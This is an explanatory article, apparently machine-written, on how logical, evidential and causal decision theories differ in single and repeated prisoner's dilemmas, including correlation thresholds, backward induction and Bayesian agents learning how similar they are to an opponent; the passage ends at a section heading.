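# Logical Decision Theory and Reasoning Depth in Repeated Games: Cooperation and Payoffs

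## The game, the decision theories, and what repetition achieves alone

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice that includes functional and updateless decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside another agent that reasons the same way. LDT is best known for its implications in the prisoner's dilemma, where two parties both gain if they cooperate, but each gains more by defecting while the other cooperates. Under LDT, two agents who know that they reason alike should cooperate, whereas under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, they should defect.

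The textbook version of this disagreement involves a single interaction. Many interactions repeat, which gives even a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate, so it is not obvious how much LDT adds in a repeated game. Reasoning depth is how far an agent goes in working out what its opponent thinks, what the opponent thinks the agent thinks, and so on. An agent can reason deeply about an opponent without believing that their choices are linked. Cooperation and payoffs also need to be measured separately, because a player who cooperates with a steady defector raises the pair's cooperation rate but earns nothing.

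### A single round

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners. Two players choose simultaneously, without communicating. The payoffs below come from Arbital's online explainer *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, which gives them in dollars. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

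| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts with 1. A player who cooperates gives up 1, and the other player gains 2. Swapping goods has the same structure. For example, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing whether the other will.

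If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it is better by 1 either way, and a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is also worse for both players than mutual cooperation. Taking turns defecting averages 1.5 each, less than the 2 each from steady cooperation.

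### What each theory holds fixed

Now suppose the two players are copies of one deterministic program. They run on separate machines, receive the same description of the game, and know that they are copies. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) analyze a version of this case with human twins in *Functional Decision Theory*. In their account, the rival theories all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they differ on which facts an agent should change and which it should hold fixed when it imagines performing a given act.

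An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) compares its options by varying its own act and whatever that act would cause, while holding everything else fixed. Its choice does not cause the other machine's choice, so the other machine's probability of cooperating, p, is the same whichever option the agent considers. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. So defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, as in the dominance argument, even if the agent knows that its opponent is a copy. Both copies defect and earn 1 each.

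An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) updates every belief correlated with its act, including beliefs about things the act does not cause. Each copy's choice is conclusive evidence of the other's, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and both copies cooperate.

LDT also recommends cooperation here, by reasoning closer to CDT's. In functional decision theory (FDT), the version that Yudkowsky and Soares develop, the agent intervenes on a variable, as in CDT, but the variable is the output of its decision function rather than one copy's physical action. Everything that does not depend on that output stays fixed, but the other copy's move changes with it because both copies compute the same function. Arbital compares this to two pocket calculators, one on Earth and one on Mars, both computing 2 + 2. No signal passes between them, yet it makes no sense to imagine one showing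 5 while the other still shows 4.

In symbols, each theory scores an act a by adding up the utilities of the possible states s, and only the probability weights change:

- CDT uses P(s | do(act = a)), where "do" means setting the act and updating only what lies causally downstream of it.
- EDT uses P(s | a), ordinary conditional probability.
- FDT uses P(s | do(output of my decision function = a)).

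*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a case in which EDT and FDT recommend different actions. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter if either the rumor is false and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the rumor is true and she will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because neither paying nor the procedure that leads to paying affects whether there are termites. EDT takes every kind of correlation into account, while FDT counts only those that run through causation or a shared computation. This difference has no effect when the agents are two copies of one program, but it can matter when the evidence of their similarity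 is statistical. Where it does not matter, the term "correlated reasoner" covers both EDT and FDT agents.

The dispute over whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy is the same as the dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in an opaque box only if it expects the chooser to leave a second, transparent box behind. One-boxers take only the opaque box, while two-boxers take both, reasoning that the money is already there or it isn't. If the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 2 when the other player cooperates and nothing otherwise, then one-boxing corresponds to cooperating and the payoffs are exactly those in the table above. Defenders of CDT argue that such problems reward irrational dispositions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which act the agent will take, and that any agent is free to take the rewarded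 one. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, but it is undisputed that a pair of CDT copies earns 1 each and a pair of EDT or LDT copies earns 2 each.

LDT agents do not always cooperate. One that cooperated with every CDT agent it met would earn 0 while they earned 3. Arbital gives the example of a rock with "cooperate" written on it, against which every decision theorist defects. LDT's recommendation depends on whether the two players' choices are linked, and the theory has no finished account of when they are. Soares and Levinstein grant that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent could learn from observation which outputs depend on which. This problem does not arise for exact copies. For agents that are only similar, the recommendation depends on the strength of the link. Kundu,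 Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express that strength as b, the probability that the other player changes its choice along with one's own.

### Repetition with no known last round

A CDT agent defects in a single round because its move has no effect on the other player's. In a repeated game, its move affects the other player's later moves, so CDT agents can cooperate without believing that their reasoning is linked. Any benefit claimed for correlated reasoning must therefore be an improvement on what CDT agents can achieve through repetition alone.

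Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Equivalently, δ is a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Both players adopt a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. A player who goes along with it collects 2 in every round, and the expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 3 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

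2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The defector gains 1 today and loses 1 in each later round, and the discounted losses add up to at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2. This requirement is modest, since a continuation probability of 1/2 gives an expected game length of two rounds. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20 and defecting is worth 12. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so cooperation breaks down.

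The threat behind grim trigger is credible because once both players expect defection forever, defecting is each one's best reply. When each strategy is a best reply to the other after every possible history, as here, game theorists call the pair a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Milder punishments can work at the same threshold. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so the defection again brings no gain once δ reaches 1/2.

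No strategy can sustain cooperation below that threshold in this game. When a player cooperates, it lowers that player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, a net gain of 1 for the pair. Let W be the largest total gain over permanent defection that the pair can get in any equilibrium. Each player who cooperates today needs future gains worth at least 1 today, and the pair's future gains are worth at most δW today, so the number of cooperators today cannot exceed δW. Each cooperator adds 1 to the joint gain, so today's joint gain is also at most δW. Adding today's gain to the future gains shows that W is at most 2δW, so W must be zero if δ is less than 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same cutoff, where the players defect in every round below 1/2 and many other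 equilibria appear at once at 1/2.

The difficulty is that the repeated game has many equilibria. A player can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. By the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, if the players are patient enough, every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than this minimum is the outcome of some equilibrium. These outcomes include steady cooperation at 2 each, taking turns defecting at 1.5 each, and a lopsided arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects in two of every five rounds, for averages of 1.2 and 2.4. The exploited player accepts this arrangement because refusing would lead to punishment and an average closer to 1.

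Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ. Against an opponent who will defect no matter what, cooperating loses 1 each round. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but not inevitable for CDT agents, so a high rate of cooperation between two patient agents is not by itself evidence that either reasons in the correlated way.

### A known last round

The outcome changes if both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so the single-round argument applies and both defect. In round 99 both know that they will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so cooperating can't earn a reward, and they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow it earn 100 each, where steady cooperation would have earned them 200 each.

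The induction needs only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds, not an exact length, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia's article credits to Gregory Kavka. A shopkeeper and a customer can work out that they will never make more than a trillion transactions, so the induction could start from the trillionth. Few people would consider that a good reason to cheat today. Except in the last few rounds, people who play long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain.

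The backward induction argument assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. An agent that reasons only a few levels deep might not carry the induction back to the first round. One example is a level-k reasoner, which best responds to an opponent it assumes is exactly one level shallower. The argument also assumes that each player keeps believing the other is rational despite evidence to the contrary. After fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, which the theory rules out, each is still supposed to expect the other to defect next. Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions undermine themselves, because a player who could make the other doubt its rationality by cooperating early might do better than one who followed the argument.

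One way to make cooperation possible in equilibrium is to relax the assumption that the number of rounds is common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this assumption is enough.

### A small doubt about the opponent

The better-known way to get cooperation keeps the length of the game known to both players but makes one of them uncertain about the other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player, Column, assigns a small probability ε to the possibility that the other, Row, can only play tit for tat. Otherwise Row is rational, and Row knows which type it is. They show that in every equilibrium of the kind they study, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of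 the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in nearly every round.

The proof relies on the fact that an early defection gives Row one good round but forfeits every later gain. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is not the tit-for-tat player. Both then know that both are rational, so by backward induction they defect until the end.

Column has good reason to risk cooperating. If n rounds remain and Column gives probability q to Row playing tit for tat, Column can cooperate until Row first defects and then defect for good. With probability q, both players cooperate for all n rounds; otherwise, Column cooperates against a defection at most once. Row can also benefit by imitating tit for tat, because a player who does so never ends up far behind its opponent. When enough rounds remain, this benefit is larger than the one-time gain from defecting.

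The running game fits the algebra of Kreps and colleagues once 1 is subtracted from every payoff. Row then imitates tit for tat with certainty as long as more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 82 rounds for a 10 percent doubt and 802 for a 1 percent doubt. Column has little to gain from defecting against such an opponent, since defecting and then returning to cooperation earns 3 and 0 instead of 2 and 2. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, nobody defects while more than 8/ε + 3 rounds remain. A 1 percent doubt therefore secures cooperation for at least the first 9,197 rounds of a 10,000-round game. In a 500-round game, the formula guarantees no cooperation at the same doubt, although Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose.

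Column may know that Row is rational, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then still imitates tit for tat, hoping to fool Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because this raises Column's own payoff. The uncertainty can also be at a higher level of what the players know about each other's knowledge. In every case, Row's rationality must never become common knowledge.

Whether doubt about the opponent produces cooperation depends heavily on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also try a milder doubt, in which each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then possible but no longer guaranteed, and if only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long enough game, an arbitrarily small chance of a suitably chosen "crazy" opponent can support, at least approximately, any outcome the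 folk theorem allows. Suspecting that the opponent plays tit for tat leads to cooperation, but suspecting that the opponent will insist on the 2.4 and 1.2 split, and defect forever if refused, can support that split instead. The problem of multiple equilibria therefore returns, and predicting cooperation requires an argument that real players suspect tit for tat in particular. The reputation model has some laboratory support. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior fairly well.

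### Where the decision theories can still differ

Causal reasoners can cooperate in repeated games if they are uncertain about when the game will end or what kind of opponent they face. Correlated reasoning can make a difference only where neither kind of uncertainty leads to cooperation, or where more than one outcome remains possible.

In a single round, two CDT copies get 1 each, while two EDT or LDT copies get 2 each. The same reasoning applies to a known last round. Reputation can no longer affect later play, so a rational CDT agent defects even if it has cooperated up to that point. If two correlated reasoners cooperate in the last round, backward induction cannot start. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this position in the discussion of *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post about a 100-round game between humanity and a machine that values only paperclips. He would cooperate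 if he expected the machine to one-box in a Newcomb's problem with himself as the predictor, and he would apply that rule equally to every round. If the machine did not behave as expected, he might well switch to tit for tat. The case for cooperating is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the opponent's choice is linked to one's own.

When players are impatient, with δ below 1/2, no threat about future rounds can sustain cooperation between two CDT agents in the running game. Two copies of an agent that uses EDT or LDT can cooperate without such a threat, because their choices are linked within the round.

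Patient players have cooperative equilibria available but may still end up in a bad one. If two CDT agents each expect the other to defect permanently, each is right, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A correlated reasoner facing a copy of itself looks for the strategy that would be best if both adopted it, which is not permanent defection at any δ. The choice is harder for players who are not copies, because they may have to decide who gets 2.4 and who gets 1.2, and knowing that they reason similarly does not obviously settle that.

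## What logical correlation adds to a repeated game

Most pairs of agents fall somewhere between being exact copies and being wholly unrelated. For these pairs, the added effect of correlated reasoning depends on how strongly the agents' choices are linked.

### The correlation b

As before, b is the probability that the other player changes its choice along with one's own. With probability 1 − b, the other player's choice stays the same.

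Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this number. Suppose both players of a symmetric game follow a strategy s, and one of them considers switching to another strategy, s′. The Nash test assumes that the opponent stays with s. In a b-similarity equilibrium, the opponent also switches to s′ with probability b. If u(x, y) is what a player using x earns against a player using y, the pair is in equilibrium when

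u(s, s) ≥ b·u(s′, s′) + (1 − b)·u(s′, s) for every alternative s′.

At b = 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, both players always switch together, so s must be the strategy that gives the highest payoff when both use it. The exact-copy case is still a fair approximation near b = 1. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, an equilibrium payoff falls short of the best shared payoff by at most (1 − b) times the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. That gap is 3 in the running game, so at b = 0.9 each player gets at least 1.7 in any equilibrium.

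In the running game, if both players are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation loses 1 and gains 2 with probability b, for an expected change of 2b − 1. If both are cooperating, switching to defection changes the expected payoff by 1 − 2b. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only b-similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2. The threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. If cooperating still costs 1 but gives the other player 5 or 10, the threshold falls to 1/5 or 1/10.

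Every symmetric game with two players and two options has a b-similarity equilibrium, but Kundu and colleagues construct a game with three options that has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1. A repeated game has many strategies, so we can't assume it has such an equilibrium.

### Why the threshold means matching three times in four

A correlation of 1/2 does not mean the players make the same choice half the time. Suppose the other player's choice matches one's own with probability m, whichever option one picks. Cooperating is then worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m is above 3/4.

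The two thresholds agree because unlinked choices sometimes match by chance. If the other player's choice is linked to yours half the time and is otherwise a fair coin flip, the choices match with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In general, a link probability of b gives a match probability of m = (1 + b)/2.

The chance of a match may also depend on which option you pick. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a measure that the philosopher David Lewis used for such cases. It is the average of two probabilities: that the other player cooperates if you do, and that the other player defects if you do. If your cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by b, this average equals (1 + b)/2, so in the running game it must exceed 75 percent.

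In Neal's example, two embezzlers named Alice and Sue can each give up $1,000 so that the other receives $1 million. Because the benefit is so large, the average only has to exceed 50.05 percent. EDT would then recommend cooperating even if Sue had only a 20 percent chance of cooperating when Alice did and a 10 percent chance when Alice did not. Neal doubts that every supporter of EDT would follow the same advice in a Newcomb problem with those odds. This doubt does not apply to the running game, because b is only 0.1 and EDT recommends defecting.

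A high rate of matching choices does not establish a link. Two players who each independently defect 90 percent of the time make the same choice in 82 percent of rounds, but b is 0.

### Combining patience and correlation

In a repeated game, an agent that takes correlation into account has two reasons not to defect. The other player may defect in the same round and may retaliate later. To combine these reasons, suppose that both players follow grim trigger and that the link holds in each round independently with probability b.

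A player who defects now gets at least 1 in this round and exactly 1 in every later round, since both players defect from then on. It also gets a bonus of 2 in the current round if the other player cooperates, which has probability 1 − b. The current round carries a share 1 − δ of the total weight of the game, so the defector's average payoff per round is

1 + 2(1 − b)(1 − δ).

Steady cooperation pays 2 per round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

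(1 − b)(1 − δ) ≤ 1/2.

With b = 0, this is the familiar requirement that δ be at least 1/2. With δ = 0, it is the single-round requirement that b be at least 1/2. Between these extremes, more correlation makes up for less patience:

| Correlation b | Smallest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

When the correlation b and the discount factor δ are both 0.3, neither correlation nor patience is enough to sustain cooperation alone, but together they are. Without correlation, defecting is worth 3.43 over the whole game and cooperating is worth 2.86. With correlation but only a single round, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2.4 and cooperating is worth 2. With both, (1 − b)(1 − δ) = 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5, and the value of defecting over the whole game falls to 2.83, slightly less than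 the 2.86 from cooperating.

The threat of permanent defection is credible when b is below 1/2. Once both players are defecting, returning to cooperation for a round changes a player's payoff by 2b − 1, which is negative in that case. When b is above 1/2, the players would not carry out the threat, but they don't need it to sustain cooperation.

The result changes if the correlation covers the whole game, so that b is the probability that the other player adopts the same policy from start to finish. If both players defect in the same round, each can infer that the other switched policy too. A player can then do better than defecting forever by defecting once, returning to cooperation if the other player also defected, and otherwise continuing to defect. At b = δ = 0.3 this plan is worth 2.96, more than the 2.86 from steady cooperation, so grim trigger is no longer stable. At b = δ = 0.4 it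 is worth 3.13, less than the 3.33 from cooperation. Patience and correlation still reinforce each other, but both must be somewhat stronger to sustain cooperation.

### A known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation between CDT players who know which round is the last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short version of the proof for games in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another.

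With correlation, cooperating in the last round of the running game changes a player's expected payoff by −1 + 2b, instead of the −1 used in this proof. If b is above 1/2, both players cooperate in the last round whatever happened earlier. Nothing they do in the round before can affect the last round, so they face the same choice there and cooperate again, and so on back to the first round. If b is below 1/2, both players defect in the last round and, by the usual argument, in every earlier round.

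A small difference in b can therefore have a large effect. In a 100-round game, two players with b = 0.49 earn 100 each, while two players with b = 0.51 earn 200 each. Patience could make up the difference in a game without a known end, but not in this one. The players must also expect the link to hold in the last round. If they expect it to fall below 1/2 by then, the unravelling starts in that round.

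A link between one player's choices in different rounds can also prevent unravelling. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) studies players who must follow grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game. Suppose such a player adds a small probability ε of defecting in each of H rounds. In the running game, the defections gain about εH, but each one also loses the player 1 in every later round, for a total loss of about εH(H − 1)/2. Grim trigger is therefore stable in any game of at least three rounds. The result depends on the restriction, because a player who could treat the last round differently would defect there. An agent that uses LDT can choose a policy that does so.

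### Opponents of different kinds

Against a CDT opponent, b is usually near 0, because an LDT player's conclusions about its own choice don't affect what the opponent does. The formulas above then reduce to the ordinary ones. Under both theories, a player should defect in a single round or a known last round, and cooperate in an open-ended game if δ is at least 1/2 and the opponent is playing grim trigger. This assumes that the CDT player cannot predict the LDT player's policy and respond to it.

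Patient copies can cooperate under either theory. CDT also allows them to defect permanently, whereas LDT copies choose the best shared policy. Steady cooperation gives each player 2 per round, and no shared policy can give both a higher average because their combined payoff in a round is at most 4.

Patient players can escape permanent defection even if they are not exact copies. Suppose again that b is the probability that the other player adopts the same policy for the whole game. A player who switches from permanent defection to grim trigger gains 1 in every round if the other player switches too, and loses 1 in the first round if not. Switching raises the player's expected payoff when b/(1 − δ) is greater than 1 − b. At δ = 0.9, this means b must exceed 1/11, or about 9 percent. Above that level, permanent defection is unstable, though other poor arrangements might remain stable.

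Copies whose histories have diverged are harder to analyze. Suppose two copies of a tit-for-tat program are cooperating, and a random error makes one of them defect. The other copy retaliates in the next round while the first returns to cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting, for an average payoff of 1.5 each per round. They run identical code but never again make the same move in the same round. Soares and Levinstein claim only that copies match when they receive the same input, and after the error the inputs differ, because one copy has defected and the other has been defected against.

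An agent that chooses a complete policy can still use its link to its copy. Both copies will follow the same policy, so it can look for one that recovers from errors. One such rule is to cooperate if the two players' last moves matched and defect otherwise. After an error, both copies defect for one round and then cooperate again. If the agent instead chooses only its current move, given its own history, the best choice depends on how strongly its output on one input is tied to its copy's output on another. FDT has no settled account of this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which agents learn from experience how far their own deliberation is evidence about others.

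### Does the copy's act vary with one's own?

These calculations show what an agent should do if it takes the link into account, but philosophers disagree about whether it should do so. Those who think it should, such as Soares and Levinstein, start from the claim that both copies would act differently if the function they both compute had a different output.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has explained how to reason from this supposition. If the function returns "defect", supposing that it returns "cooperate" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so one could derive both that the copy would cooperate and that it would defect.

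Schwarz also asks what else we should suppose would change if FDT gave a different answer to one problem. Would its answers to other problems change too? The question is pressing in a repeated game, where every possible history presents the agent with a new problem.

Soares and Levinstein concede that they have no full theory of such suppositions, but reply that the dependencies are clear in the cases they discuss. This reply is reasonable for exact copies with the same input, but not for copies with different histories. Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation, which could at least be true.

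EDT avoids the difficulty because it needs only conditional probabilities, but it faces another objection. Suppose Alice and Sue share a trait that inclines them both to defect. Once Alice notices her own inclination, she already has the evidence about Sue, and her final choice adds no further evidence. In a reply that Neal quotes, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that if they instead share a way of deliberating, Alice cannot know what it will lead her to choose until she has decided, so her decision is still evidence about Sue's.

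### Should an agent count what it does not cause?

A causal decision theorist can accept that the copies will make the same move and still recommend defection, because the dominance argument compares cooperation and defection with the other copy's move held fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reply that this comparison includes impossible outcomes, since two identical deterministic agents in the same situation cannot act differently. They do agree with CDT that someone who can alter an agent's code after it has been copied, but before it acts, should make it defect, since the alteration does not affect the other copy.

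Neal defends CDT by looking at where the correlation comes from in realistic cases. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts what one particular person will do, but Sue's choice is no more a prediction of Alice's than of any other embezzler's. Alice's own choice only gives her information about the kind of people she and Sue are, which she cannot control.

Neal uses an election to show why such information is a poor guide to action. Suppose you are a conscientious person who supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. Your decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, which is bad news for your candidate. EDT can therefore advise you to stay home even if voting costs nothing. Neal thinks EDT's advice to cooperate sounds better only because it happens to agree with our moral intuitions.

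A defender of FDT can answer that only some correlations count, as in the termite letter case. The other voters' decisions would matter only if they depended on the same computation as one's own. This condition is clear for copies but much less clear for strangers who share a personality trait, and settling that case would require the missing theory of similarity.

Some positions fall between the two camps. Neal accepts that one-boxing is right if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts in detail. The chooser might then be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT itself recommends one-boxing. This argument does not directly apply to a game between copies, where the other copy is a separate player with its own payoff. Wolfgang Spohn, whose work Meulemans and colleagues discuss, defends a form of equilibrium in which players' choices depend on each other,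 arguing that their decision processes can be causally linked. Kundu and colleagues take no side. They propose the b-similarity equilibrium as a description of how some agents behave, and note that a causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation would defect at any value of b.

### Does earning more show that a choice is rational?

Proponents of LDT point out that LDT copies earn more than CDT copies in a single round. Schwarz replies that which agent does better depends on how one measures success, since a defector always earns 1 more if the other player's move is held fixed. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he thinks the right test is how well each theory does across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

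He also gives a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which makes him miserable.

One reader commented that a case like this is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike, and that if they are only likely to, FDT still makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he had meant the uncertain version, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by its results in the situation at hand or by the results of being an agent who makes it, and comparing payoffs does not settle that disagreement.

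Schwarz's more practical point is that one can also build cooperative agents by giving a CDT agent some concern for others. In the running game, suppose an agent values each unit of the other player's payoff at w units of its own. Cooperating then changes its utility by 2w − 1, so it cooperates when w is above 1/2, the same threshold as for b. But against a steady defector, the caring agent continues to cooperate and earns 0, while a correlated reasoner sees that b is 0 and defects.

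Neal has a different objection to the comparison of payoffs. If members of one population meet at random and a fraction q of them cooperate, cooperators in the running game earn 2q on average and defectors earn 1 + 2q. Cooperators might earn more than defectors if there were several groups with different rates of cooperation and people met only members of their own group. But Neal argues that this gives no individual a reason to cooperate, since nobody chooses their group.

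This is a strong objection to cooperating with a stranger on the basis of a weak statistical resemblance. It has less force against cooperating with a copy, where cooperators do earn more. An LDT agent that meets a random stranger with b near 0 would defect anyway.

### Are real agents similar enough?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this reasoning can apply to real agents, who seldom meet copies of themselves, because an exact copy isn't necessary. If the other player makes the same choice 90 percent of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. They add that extreme cases are still useful for working out what a good decision procedure would be.

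A 90 percent match of this kind corresponds to b = 0.8. Ordinary resemblance between people gives a far smaller b, which can be calculated from Neal's model of Alice and Sue. Alice does not know what fraction of people like her cooperate, and she treats her own choice as one more observation. If her prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen n people, half of whom cooperated, then b is 1/(n + 1). Under EDT, when cooperating costs $1,000 and $1 million is at stake, Alice should cooperate as long as n is below about 1,000. In the running game, n would have to be below 1. If she has seen just two people, one who cooperated and one who defected, b is only 1/3.

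Repetition weakens this kind of link further. Each move Alice observes adds to what she knows, so she learns less about the other player from her own next choice. A link that rests on ignorance about people in general is therefore strongest in the first round and nearly gone by the end of a long game, when cooperation in a known last round would depend on it.

The case is better for software. Kundu and colleagues point out that two AI agents may run the same underlying model, which gives their choices a common source that two people do not have. Exact copies are still rare, since the agents would also need the same instructions, supporting software and numerical precision. Close similarity in general does not guarantee a high b in a particular game. If a programmer copies an agent and adds one line that makes the copy defect against the original, the two will agree on every other problem,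 but b will be 0 in this game.

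## Agents that infer from play how similar they are

Two agents that meet for the first time usually do not know b, the correlation between their choices. An agent that overestimates b will cooperate with players who exploit it, and one that underestimates b will defect against its own copy. A designer could give the agent a similarity score or let it read the other player's code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that start out unsure whether the other player resembles them and revise that belief as they play, without needing the score or the code.

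### Where ordinary Bayesian learners end up

These agents are based on a 1993 result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Kalai and Lehrer studied players who know their own payoffs but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the other might follow, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

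The result requires each prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the other player's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. This is enough for each player's predictions to converge to what the other actually does, because the expected total prediction error over the infinite game is finite. If the true strategy has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, for example, that total is at most about 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000.

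Once the predictions are nearly right, the players are close to a subjective Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs and those beliefs match everything that actually happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened if a player had acted differently. For example, two players might cooperate forever because each believes that the other would answer a defection with permanent defection. If one of them would in fact have forgiven a defection, the other never learns this because it never defects.

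In a repeated game where everyone sees every move, such mistakes make no difference to the outcome. If each player's strategy were changed so that it really would respond to a defection as the other player expects, the players would go on making the same moves. Each strategy would then be a best response to the other's real strategy, so the pair would be in a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer could therefore show that Bayesian learners with a grain of truth eventually play, to within any chosen margin, as they would in some Nash equilibrium.

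This does not make them cooperate. When δ = 0, the players care only about the current round, and the running game's only Nash equilibrium is permanent defection. The learners end up there even if they are exact copies. Patient learners may end up in any of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows, including bad ones.

### Agents that predict their own moves

Kalai and Lehrer's players form beliefs only about other players, while the embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also form beliefs about themselves. Each of their hypotheses is a complete "universe" that specifies the agent's own policy and everyone else's. The agent does not know which universe it is in, so it is unsure what it will do, and it learns from its own moves as well as the other player's.

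Within any one universe, the players choose independently in each round, given the history, so neither move causes the other. The moves are correlated from the agent's perspective because it is uncertain which universe is real. Suppose some of the plausible universes contain two copies of one policy. Cooperating would rule out the universes in which both copies defect at this point, so the other player's cooperation would become more likely.

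The agent applies EDT to one action at a time. A CDT version would learn from the other player's moves but would not treat its own moves as evidence. The framework does not use FDT because FDT is hard to formalize for long sequences of actions, and because today's AI prediction models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities.

Embedded agents differ from Kalai and Lehrer's players only if their prior links their own policy to the other player's. Without such a link, they learn nothing about the other player from their own moves and behave exactly like ordinary Bayesian learners.

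The strength of the link for a particular universe is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability that the agent's policy and its environment occur together, and it is divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a 25 percent chance to the other player being an exact copy, and gives a particular policy a probability of 1 percent. The universe where both players follow that policy then has a probability of about 0.26 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the two policies were independent. The ratio is about 26, so the strength of the link is about 4.7 bits.

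Linked beliefs can also be useful apart from cooperation, because an agent that expects similar players to act alike can use what it knows about itself to predict them in situations it has never seen. If the universes occur as often as the agent's prior implies, its predictions are on average at least as good as they would be without the link.

### Two copies that do not know they are copies

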